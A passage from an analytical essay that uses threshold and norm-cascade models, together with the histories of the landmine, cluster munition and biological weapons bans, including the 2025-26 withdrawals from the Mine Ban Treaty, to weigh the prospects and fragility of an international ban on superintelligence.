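Granovetter saw that this kind of behaviour would complicate his model, which assumes that each person's net benefit from joining crosses zero at most once as the group grows. He gives the example of choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar town, where a diner may avoid a place that is empty but also one that is too crowded to get a table. Similarly, a cautious rioter might join once half the crowd has and leave once 90 per cent has, fearing that so large a riot would bring reprisals. A government could behave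 this way if social pressure built up early and the prize became tempting only when nearly everyone had stopped. The model might then never settle, because states would keep joining and leaving.

Applying k to all states exaggerates the problem, however. The prize for the United States or China hardly changes when a country without an AI industry joins the ban, but it does change when the other stops. All members can apply pressure, though the size of the prize depends mainly on a few countries.

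Even for those few, k may not be positive. A government that is racing because it wants to dominate will see a rival's withdrawal as an opportunity. But if it is racing because it fears what the rival would do with superintelligence, a withdrawal it can verify removes its main reason to build. In that case k is negative, and restraint by one rival makes restraint by the other more likely. Most governments probably have both motives. Much of the disagreement about whether early movers help or harm the prospects for a ban is about which motive is stronger, and governments have an incentive to claim that fear is their only one.

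### When restraint pays for itself

If b is larger than c, a state abstains without any pressure, even when x is zero, which makes it one of Granovetter's instigators. If Des Browne is right that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, b is larger than c for every state.

If every government accepted that, they would all stop at about the same time, and there would be no cascade. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of people in the street who put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They are reacting to the rain, not to one another. He adds that the threshold model is of little interest when most thresholds are either zero or 100 per cent, because then hardly anyone's behaviour depends on what others do. The same could be true of superintelligence. States with nothing to lose would renounce it as soon as someone asked, and states that hoped to win would refuse however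 many others had joined.

The size of b depends on how much safer a state becomes through its own restraint, so a state can believe the danger is great and still have a small b. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at 100 and stopping would cost it 3. If it thinks its withdrawal would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, because several rivals would carry on, b is 1 and it keeps building. Another government with the same values and costs, and the same fear of superintelligence, might be one of two serious contenders and think its withdrawal would reduce the chance by ten points. Its b is then 10, and it stops.

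Evidence and social pressure can also work together. The ten high-cost states in the first case fell short by 3 at the start. With 95 per cent of states inside the ban and s at 1, they fall short by 2.05, so new evidence of danger, or trade measures that changed the cost, would have a gap about a third smaller to close. This is probably the best argument for a cascade among states that could never build superintelligence, since it can make it easier for something else to move the leaders. The argument depends on k being small, though, because a growing prize could cancel the cascade's contribution.

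### How good is the one-third figure?

Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of all states, which campaigners might take as a target, rests on two cases, women's suffrage and the ban on landmines. By May 1997 some 60 states, roughly a third, supported the landmine ban, and about twice as many had joined the treaty by the end of that year.

Both norms succeeded, which greatly weakens the evidence. Any norm that nearly every state adopts must pass the one-third mark at some point, so finding that point in a successful norm's history doesn't show that anything special happened then. To test the figure, researchers would also need to study norms that stalled after reaching a third of states and norms that took off much earlier. Temperance never tipped, but Finnemore and Sikkink don't report what share of states had adopted it.

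Studying only successes can mislead when those successes were partly luck. Granovetter imagined a city in which thresholds have the same even spread as in his first example, and crowds of 100 gather at random. In more than half of these crowds, at most one person riots, because the crowd lacks either an instigator or anyone willing to go second. Somebody who studied only the large riots would conclude that the city was full of people ready to riot, and would miss the many crowds from the same population in which almost nobody rioted.

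The evidence for tipping in women's suffrage is stronger than a simple count of adopting countries, because both the pace of adoption and the reasons for it changed after 1930. But this doesn't prove that countries were responding to one another. France, Italy and Japan all gave women the vote between 1944 and 1946, when the war and its aftermath had shaken politics in all three. Some of the later adopters may have been reacting to the same events rather than to each other.

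The one-third figure is also only a minimum. Tipping rarely happens before a third of states adopt a norm, but that does not mean the norm will take off once they do. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that where a norm has a treaty, its entry into force may be a useful sign that the norm has reached critical mass. By that measure, the landmine norm would have reached it at a lower share, because the treaty needed only forty ratifications to enter into force, about a fifth of the world's states. The negotiators chose that number themselves.

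A simple count of states also leaves out who influences whom. Granovetter gives the example of a person with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd of 100, where 48 have joined a riot. He would not join if he gave everyone equal weight. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom are rioting, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, it is as if 63 people out of 120 had joined, or 52.5 per cent, so he joins. A government may similarly care far more about its allies and rivals than about the other members of the United Nations, in which case the global share is a poor guide to what it will do.

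A better approach would be to estimate each state's threshold from its characteristics and then predict where adoption will stop. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tried this with family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the method did worse than ordinary statistics. Above that level it did much better, though some of the characteristics may have been results of family planning instead of causes. Nobody is likely to get such data on states and superintelligence, since there are fewer than 200 states and no earlier ban closely resembles this one.

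There is reasonably good evidence that some norms tip, but poor evidence that they do so once a third of states have adopted them. Even if a third is about right for women's suffrage, it is probably too low for a ban on superintelligence, because governments would give up much more by adopting one.

### Tipping in a naming game

Laboratory experiments avoid selecting only successes, because the experimenters can set the size of the minority in advance and see when it fails. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They could see what their partner had typed but didn't know who the partner was or how many people were in the group.

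Paired players earned ten cents each if they chose the same name and lost ten cents each if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then had a few confederates, who looked like ordinary players, start using a different name and stick to it whatever happened.

Minorities of up to 21 per cent failed to establish the new name in all five groups, where on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using it at the end. In the five groups with minorities of 25 per cent or more, most of the ordinary players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The results fit a model in which people choose the name they have met most often in about their last twelve rounds. This model predicts a tipping point slightly above 24 per cent.

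This is good evidence that tipping points exist in at least one kind of social system, but Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal value. In their model, the required minority depends on how far back people remember, and it reaches 40 per cent if people take their last 100 meetings into account (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Supplementary Materials*). The result also does not confirm the one-third figure, because the 25 per cent is a committed minority that never gives way, while a third of all states would include governments that had merely followed others.

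The larger difficulty is that agreeing on a name is a coordination problem. Players don't care whether the face is called Mary or something else, as long as they both choose the same name. Once a group has switched, anyone who goes back to the old name loses money. But with superintelligence, a state may gain most by breaking the rule when everyone else keeps it.

The game also penalises disagreement automatically. Each player who met a confederate and typed the old name immediately lost ten cents. A state that continues to build superintelligence loses nothing just because its neighbours have stopped, so other governments have to decide to punish it, and doing so partly hurts them too. The confederates also had no stake in the outcome and could hold out for as long as the experimenters wished, whereas an early mover on superintelligence would risk its own security.

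Centola and colleagues also simulated people who prefer one of the names. A committed minority could still overturn the established name even when everyone liked it twice as much as the new one. This seems closer to a costly norm, but the simulated players still get nothing from their preferred name unless somebody else uses it too. A country with superintelligence would not need its rivals' agreement to benefit from it.

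*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested a situation with more conflict. Participants' preferences shifted gradually away from an existing norm, so each person had to weigh the benefit of breaking it against the penalty for not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 per cent of the groups. When participants set the penalty themselves, they made it too high, and harmful norms survived. The first people to break the norm tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

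These results suggest that a race to superintelligence could continue even after most of the governments in it came to prefer stopping, if each expected to suffer for stopping first. They also show that threshold models can predict well when somebody knows how much people lose by changing first, as the experimenters did but campaigners don't. But the participants who changed their behaviour were switching to something they had come to prefer, which a government that wants to win the race would not be doing if it stopped.

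## How the landmine and cluster munition bans spread, and why some states left

The landmine ban is the other case behind the one-third figure. It is a harder test of the life-cycle model than women's suffrage, because governments had to give up a weapon their armies owned. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or trade antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Members must also destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help survivors. Campaigners got their treaty in about five years, without the United States, Russia or China. Since 2025 five members have left, so the treaty is also evidence of what happens when a norm becomes harder to follow after states have adopted it.

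### How the campaign got its treaty

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They first sought a ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. At a conference in Vienna in 1995, the members banned blinding lasers but could not agree on mines. When talks resumed in Geneva the following spring, governments tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them.

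Richard Price, whose work on chemical weapons appeared earlier, also studied the campaign against landmines in a 1998 article. Campaigners collected information about mine injuries and built an international network to spread it, which led people to see mines as a humanitarian emergency rather than a routine military supply. They linked the proposed ban to rules that armies already accepted, above all the duty to spare civilians. They also demanded that governments explain in public why they needed mines, which shifted the burden of proof onto the armies.

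Many armies struggled to meet that burden. A 1996 Red Cross study of mines in 26 conflicts since 1940 concluded that the harm they did far outweighed their limited military value. Campaigners could therefore make a strategic case as well as a moral one, telling governments that they would lose little military advantage under a ban. Des Browne makes a similar claim about superintelligence, but the Red Cross had evidence from half a century of wars.

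In October 1996 about fifty governments that favoured a ban met in Ottawa. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been negotiated. Austria drafted a text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that endorsed the aim of a ban could take full part, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so no single government could weaken the treaty. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of several years and a right to withdraw in wartime. It got none of these and did not join the treaty.

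About 60 states supported the ban by May 1997. Finnemore and Sikkink think that support from Britain and France, both critical states, could well have contributed to the cascade later that year. But Labour won the British election that May with a manifesto promise to ban landmines, and the Socialists took office in France in June. Social pressure from other states may have helped put the issue on those parties' agendas, though the timing of British and French support owes a lot to the two elections.

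South Africa, which had made and exported landmines, renounced them unilaterally in February 1997. Finnemore and Sikkink credit its decision under Nelson Mandela to support the treaty with great influence, especially in Africa. A South African diplomat then chaired the Oslo talks.

On December 3, 1997, 122 states signed the landmine treaty, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearbook of the landmine campaign and its sister coalition on cluster munitions (ICBL-CMC). Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that 124 states ratified it that month. Signing announces an intention to join, but the treaty binds a state only once it ratifies. By March 1, 1999, when the treaty entered into force, 44 signatories had ratified it. Another 89 did so later, most recently the Marshall Islands in March 2025.

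Well over half the world's states had signed the landmine ban by the end of 1997, but more than a year later fewer than a quarter had ratified it. Whether a norm has passed a third of states therefore depends on what counts as adopting it, and the same will apply to any tally of governments that oppose superintelligence.

Axworthy's deadline explains some of the doubling of support between May and December 1997, although the rise looks like a textbook cascade. Governments that might have spread their decisions over several years had to decide before the signing ceremony.

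### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some fail to go off and later kill people, much as landmines do. Campaigners and sympathetic governments banned them by repeating the Ottawa method. Talks in the consensus forum failed again in November 2006. Norway invited willing governments to meet in Oslo the following February, and 46 of them agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Ninety-four signed it that December, and it entered into force in August 2010.

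Britain was again the most important state to change its position. It had used cluster munitions in Iraq and began the talks hoping to keep some of them. During the Dublin conference, the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up all of them.

Two provisions of the convention also made it easier for states to join. One exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy enough, can find a single target and can disable itself, which let several European armies keep modern anti-tank shells. The other allows members to fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions, so NATO governments could sign without endangering their alliance with the United States. The Mine Ban Treaty had made a similar concession by excluding anti-vehicle mines.

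### A cascade that campaigners engineered

Scholars usually argue that new international norms succeed either because a great power promotes them or despite great-power opposition. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) studies the landmine and cluster munition treaties and argues that a norm can also take off because great powers oppose it.

In Petrova's account, campaigners and leading states engineered these cascades, which began earlier than Finnemore and Sikkink's life-cycle model predicts. States also joined for different reasons. Finnemore and Sikkink describe states imitating their peers and yielding to censure. Petrova finds that early adopters wanted to be leaders, and that campaigners won them over more with praise than by shaming laggards.

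Great-power opposition presumably helps because it lets other states lead. If the United States had led the campaign against landmines, Canada would have been one supporter among many. With the United States outside, a middle-sized country could host the conference, draft the text and take the credit. The absence of the great powers also spared supporters a long negotiation over exceptions. In the threshold formula, praise adds to a state's own gain from restraint when few others have adopted the norm and social pressure is still weak, but this gain shrinks as more states join.

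Governments' ambition to lead is useful to campaigners against superintelligence, who also face reluctant great powers, because several middle powers like to lead on questions of international law. In the landmine campaign, appealing to this ambition worked well on governments that had almost no use for the weapon, such as Canada, which faced no threat of land invasion. Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and had planned to defend it partly with mines. Praise and the example of its Nordic neighbours took fifteen years to help bring it into the treaty, in 2012.

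Great-power opposition also has a drawback, since the great powers stay outside the treaty. The landmine ban could still do a lot of good without them, because every country that stops laying mines protects its own people, whatever Russia does.

### What the holdouts did

By late 2025, 94 states had destroyed a total of more than 55 million antipersonnel mines under the Mine Ban Treaty, according to ICBL-CMC. Greece and Ukraine missed their destruction deadlines, in 2008 and 2010 respectively, and still have stocks.

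Effects on states outside the treaty are better evidence for a norm, because those states had no legal duty to comply. More than fifty countries had made antipersonnel mines at some point. In 2025, ICBL-CMC listed twelve states that made them or reserved the right to do so, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing them. Open trade in mines had almost ended. The United States exported none from 1992 until late 2024, when it announced transfers to Ukraine. It had not used any since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002.

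Holdouts also changed how they talked. Each year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution that urges all states to join. The first vote, in 1997, was 142 to none with 18 abstentions. In 2024 it was 173 to one, the highest support on record, with only Russia against. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea explained that they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but had special security needs. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in the excuses that governments offer, and by that test the norm clearly reached these countries. But voting for the resolution can commit a state to very little. Singapore voted in favour while defending its right to acquire arms for self-defence, and it stayed on the list of twelve.

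Observers disagree about how much of the restraint comes from the norm. The American moratorium on exports began in October 1992, five years before the treaty and in the same month that the campaign was founded, so neither can have caused it, though revulsion at mine injuries motivated all three. The United States used almost no antipersonnel mines in its long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The norm may explain this, but so may the kind of war it was fighting, since an army that patrols among civilians and wants to move freely has little use for mines.

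Some states outside the treaty did see a use for mines, and they laid them. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since ICBL-CMC began publishing its yearbook in 1999. Russia has laid them across Ukraine since 2022. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026), citing the latest edition of the yearbook, reported that the contamination there reflects the most extensive use of mines in decades.

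Casualty figures are mixed too. The recorded number of people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war fell below 3,500 in 2013. It has since doubled, and the 2025 total of at least 6,929 was the highest since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). These totals are a poor measure of the treaty's effect because they include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, old mines that refugees encounter on their way home, and devices that armed groups build themselves. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540. But casualties from factory-made mines had tripled in four years, which is hard to explain except by greater use by armies.

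### Five members leave

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. On March 18 of that year, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to choose new weapons. Finland's prime minister followed on April 1, saying that his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more options to prepare for a changing security environment.

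ICBL-CMC gives the dates of the withdrawals, and Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, give the years in which the five had joined:

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
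| Poland | 2012 | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

Abramson (2026) noted in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention, the first state to do so. Its parliament approved the withdrawal in July 2024, and it took effect on March 6, 2025. The other four states had never joined that convention.

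Surprisingly, the armed forces of Finland, Latvia and Estonia had seen little need for antipersonnel mines or for withdrawal before their governments moved to leave the ban. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces said they did not consider the mines a critical capability and had adapted to doing without them. Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving after an assessment in January 2024. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that far more efficient weapons existed, that mines did little against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many people. In December 2024 the commander of the Estonian forces told a parliamentary committee that Estonia currently had no need to withdraw in order to defend itself, but the defence minister recommended withdrawal three months later.

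Russia's war against Ukraine was three years old by then, so the invasion alone can't explain the change. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* points to recent suggestions that the United States might attach conditions to its promise to defend its NATO allies. A government that doubts its main ally may want every weapon it can get, and may also want to show its voters and its enemy that it is serious. Some of the value of leaving probably came from announcing it. What a government believes it gives up by following a norm can therefore rise sharply within a few months while its own experts' opinion of the weapon stays the same, which complicates the idea of strategic cost.

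The treaty's exit rules probably hastened the decision. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop members from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But the rule also gives a country that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

### Ukraine and the United States

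Ukraine, which had joined the landmine treaty in 2005, could not leave because it was at war. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the end of the war with Russia. The accompanying bill cited a rule of international law that lets a state suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that when it joined, it had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

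ICBL-CMC rejects the argument. The treaty forbids mines under any circumstances and allows no reservations, and Ukraine knew when it ratified that this covered all wars, whoever started them. According to the trade publication Counter-IED Report, the Swiss government also decided to object in October 2025 because it considered the suspension incompatible with international law. Ukraine went ahead with the suspension. It has been using and producing antipersonnel mines, some 3D-printed and some dropped by drones, according to the 2026 yearbook cited in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

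Some of Ukraine's mines came from the United States. In June 2022 the Biden administration promised not to export antipersonnel mines, and not to help anyone use them outside the Korean peninsula. In November and December 2024 it announced two transfers to Ukraine, apparently ending the 1992 moratorium. The Trump administration reversed the earlier limits on American use in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The 2026 yearbook names the United States as a possible user of mines and cites inconclusive visual evidence that American forces scattered anti-vehicle mines from the air in Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

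American policy had changed before. President Obama limited the use of mines to Korea in 2014, President Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. When a president follows a norm without joining the treaty, the next president is free to drop it. The reversals suggest that American restraint depended heavily on who was in office, although the United States had behaved much like a member for two decades and campaigners could reasonably cite this as proof that the norm bound even the most powerful holdout.

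### Local retreat or general decay

Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, saw the first withdrawal announcements as an erosion of a thirty-year global norm (Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*). So far, judging by the membership figures, it looks more like a regional retreat. Six NATO members have land borders with Russia, and five of them left. Sweden and Romania, which are close to the war but don't border Russia, stayed. By late November 2026, the treaty had 162 members. No other member had withdrawn, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined in 2025 and Lebanon in 2026, during a conflict of its own.

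Norway, the sixth NATO member bordering Russia, stayed in the landmine treaty and publicly expressed concern about the withdrawals. It had hosted the landmine negotiations and started the process against cluster munitions. This past leadership may have kept it from leaving, since a government that has built part of its international reputation on a norm would lose more by abandoning it. The five that left had all joined between 2003 and 2012, well after the first wave of members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined around the time they entered NATO and the European Union, when each had good reason to look like a normal European state. One country is not enough to show that leaders are more likely than followers to keep a norm, and Norway's border with Russia is short, remote and far to the north, which could also explain why it stayed.

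The five governments seem to have withdrawn mainly in response to the same threat from Russia rather than to one another, like Weber's people putting up umbrellas in the rain. Finnish politicians and former officials were already campaigning for withdrawal in November 2024, months before the joint statement. Each departure might still have made the next easier, in a small reverse cascade. Leaving together certainly spread the blame and probably made the final step easier.

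Research on the decay of norms helps somewhat in judging how serious the damage is. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2020) distinguishes disputes over whether a norm applies in a given case from disputes over whether the norm is right at all. Disputes over application are normal and can even strengthen a norm by clarifying its meaning, while disputes over validity are more likely to weaken it.

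Most of what governments have said about mines since 2025 is about how the ban applies to particular cases. Ukraine claims an exception for the length of one war. The five departing states had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine, and they defended leaving by citing conditions in their own region, without claiming that mines are acceptable weapons for everyone. When Thailand accused Cambodia in July 2025 of laying new mines on their border, Cambodia denied it, as a state does when it accepts that the act would be wrong. But the Mine Ban Treaty allows no exceptions. A member that believes the ban shouldn't apply to its own case has to leave or break the law, as Ukraine has done, so a disagreement about how the ban applies damages the treaty as much as an outright rejection would.

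Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), argue that norms collapse when violations go unpunished and others begin to copy them. By this measure, the landmine norm looks weaker. At least 22 members expressed deep concern about the withdrawals, as did the African Group, the UN secretary-general and 101 Nobel laureates, and more than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition. Even so, ICBL-CMC called the public reaction of other members relatively muted. No one imposed sanctions on the five states that withdrew, or seriously proposed any. Ukraine remained the largest recipient of international money for mine clearance and related work, receiving a third of the total in 2024. Cutting that money would have harmed people living among the mines, and most donors want Ukraine to win. Governments are reluctant to enforce norms against friendly states in danger,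 even though those states are the most likely to break them.

New production could weaken the ban beyond Russia's neighbours. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and its officials have raised the possibility of exporting them to allies, according to The National. An export industry would give a European government a commercial interest in other countries' use of mines. If Poland exports them, or a treaty member far from Russia withdraws, it will be much harder to argue that the retreat is local.

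### Whether the five had ever internalized the norm

A fair test of whether Finland and Poland had internalized the norm against mines has to use evidence from before their withdrawals. Their parliaments debated the norm in 2025 and dropped it, so it was not internalized there that year if an internalized norm is one that nobody debates. But this reasoning is nearly circular. If abandoning a norm always shows that it was never internalized, internalization cannot be used to predict which states will leave.

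Some of that evidence pointed to a strong norm. All five states regularly took part in the treaty's meetings and voted for the annual UN resolution. But Finland's diplomacy was a poor guide to its later decision. In October 2024 it joined the other Nordic countries in a statement that reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty and urged every state to join without delay. Less than six months later, its government announced preparations to leave.

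Two other facts should have raised doubts about Finland's commitment. It joined the landmine treaty fifteen years after the first signatories, and it kept more than 12,000 mines for training and research. The treaty permits this, but only Bangladesh kept a similar number.

Finnemore and Sikkink expect professionals and civil servants to carry a norm through its last stage, and in Latvia and Estonia the armed forces had adjusted to life without mines and advised their governments to stay in the treaty. But the Latvian commander defended the ban by saying that other weapons worked better, and his Estonian colleague said that there was no need to leave at present. Such judgements about usefulness can change with the threat, or be overruled by a minister who weighs the risks differently. By contrast, hardly any European general would explain why his army has no poison gas by saying that artillery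 is more efficient. As far as their statements show, the officers had adopted the behaviour that the norm requires without coming to believe that using mines was shameful.

A prohibition on superintelligence could be fragile in the same way if it depends on the prediction that superintelligence would destroy its builder. It would hold while governments believed the prediction, but a frightened government can change its mind quickly. Finland, Latvia and Estonia left a treaty that their own armed forces had said they could accept, which suggests that even a norm that is easy to follow can fail during a security scare when governments support it mainly for practical reasons.

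The treaty has slowed the return of mines because it required members to destroy their stocks, so armies that now want mines must first have them made. Finland plans to begin production in 2028, about three years after it announced that it would leave, and Polish factories were due to start at the end of 2026 at the earliest. Other governments can use such a delay to react. A state that left a ban on superintelligence with its chips, researchers and existing models intact might need much less time to resume work.

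## When a leading power gives up a weapon first

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions won treaties that the United States did not join. A ban on superintelligence could hardly work without it, because American companies lead the field, so it matters what happens when the leading country stops first. The United States has twice done something similar. In November 1969 it renounced biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own. In April 2022 it promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, although neither Russia nor China had agreed to do so.

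### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The American biological weapons programme dated from the Second World War. By 1969 it had become a political burden because the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn attention to the army's other work on chemical and biological weapons. Declassified papers collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) show that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected criticism to grow. Morton Halperin, an arms control strategist then working in the White House, supported the idea. The review began in May and took about six months.

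The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, summarised the arguments for a meeting in late October. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict the effects or confine them to the target. The agents also decayed, so the army had to keep replacing its stocks. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, both sides would be using nuclear weapons, so germs would probably add nothing. Retaliating in kind made little sense because it would take too long to detect an attack, reply to it and infect the enemy's population. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Agents that made people ill without killing them might help against a poorly equipped enemy that couldn't hit back, but would hardly help against anyone else.

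The staff set out four options, ranging from a full arsenal to research for defence only. Keeping a full arsenal would have meant expanding the existing programme, and the staff called the political consequences unacceptable. Laird's department recommended research for defence only, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

Scientists were pushing in the same direction. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave his former colleague Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. Foreign opinion also played some part. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises a letter in which the American ambassador to the United Nations warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government didn't settle its position.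 The life-cycle model describes this kind of pressure, but yielding to it was easy once most of the government had decided that the weapons were of little use.

Nixon announced the decision on November 25, saying that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States would destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living things produce. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

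Nixon immediately gave up biological weapons, which his advisers thought nearly useless, but kept a stockpile of about 30,000 tons of chemical weapons, which they thought he might need. He promised only not to use the chemical weapons first. The same review had found a better military argument for them, since an army under gas attack could reply in kind and force its enemy to fight in masks and protective clothing too. It had also found that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons in Europe. The National Security Council's formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), even told officials to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". The United States did not agree to eliminate its chemical weapons until 1993, in a treaty that Russia also signed and that provides for inspections.

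Jonathan Tucker, who traced the administration's decision-making in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), was less sure that biological weapons were useless. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, he noted that secret American field trials had shown they could kill on a mass scale. He found it plausible that American planners feared poor countries would acquire them as a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal. On this view, the renunciation was partly meant to mislead those countries into thinking germ weapons weren't worth the effort.

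If Tucker is right, the United States gave up a weapon that worked. But it lost little power, because its nuclear weapons could serve the same purpose, and it stood to gain if other countries lost interest in biological weapons.

### From the American decision to a treaty

Before the United States acted, Britain had already ended its own offensive programme and proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which diplomats had until then always discussed together with chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed separating the two until March 1971. That August, the two superpowers submitted identical draft treaties.

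Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the superpowers' text left out two important parts of the British draft: on-site inspections and a ban on research. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, but nobody is responsible for checking that they comply. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia still does.

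The convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and more than a hundred states signed it that year. It entered into force in March 1975, after 22 states had ratified it, and nearly 190 now belong to it. Israel, the best-known non-member, has never signed it.

The American decision probably made this treaty possible, at least so soon. The United States could hardly have supported the British draft while keeping a biological arsenal, and the National Security Council staff had told Nixon's advisers that research for defence only was the one option compatible with the draft. It's less clear that the American example changed Soviet minds. Moscow reversed its position sixteen months after Nixon's announcement, when it wanted better relations with Washington, and it could break the treaty without much risk of getting caught.

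### What the Soviet Union did

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. By Leitenberg's account, the expanded programme included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, spread across several ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested thirteen agents with their delivery systems.

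In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) tried to work out why Moscow expanded its programme just as Washington was ending its own. The documents that would settle the question remain secret. Most of what historians know comes from Biopreparat scientists, who didn't have clearance to see how the top leadership made decisions, so any account of Soviet motives is partly guesswork.

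The politics of Soviet science seem to be part of the explanation. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and by the late 1960s Soviet biology was far behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons and that the Americans would probably use it that way. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said the party would not fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

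His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military programme. Smirnov's opponents in the defence ministry thought that germ weapons were ineffective and that the growing nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary. American officials had reached much the same conclusion in 1969, and Zilinskas thinks the American decision might have strengthened the Soviet doubters. This is the clearest sign in either case of how a leading power's restraint could influence a rival, by giving an argument to people in the rival's government who already wanted to stop. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, the argument failed because Smirnov could say that the Americans were lying and had moved their weapons work into companies and universities.

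The United States had made some effort to prove its sincerity. It let American and foreign journalists watch the destruction of its stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. At mandatory briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the Soviet programme that American weapons research continued. Zilinskas believes that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false, but that lower officials often had no way to challenge what they heard.

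American agencies gave the Soviet Union more reason to be suspicious. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed it false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon ordered an end to the offensive biological programme in November 1969, a double agent told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out about the operation in early 1971 and had it stopped by the middle of that year. The CIA also violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. This came out only during a Senate investigation in 1975.

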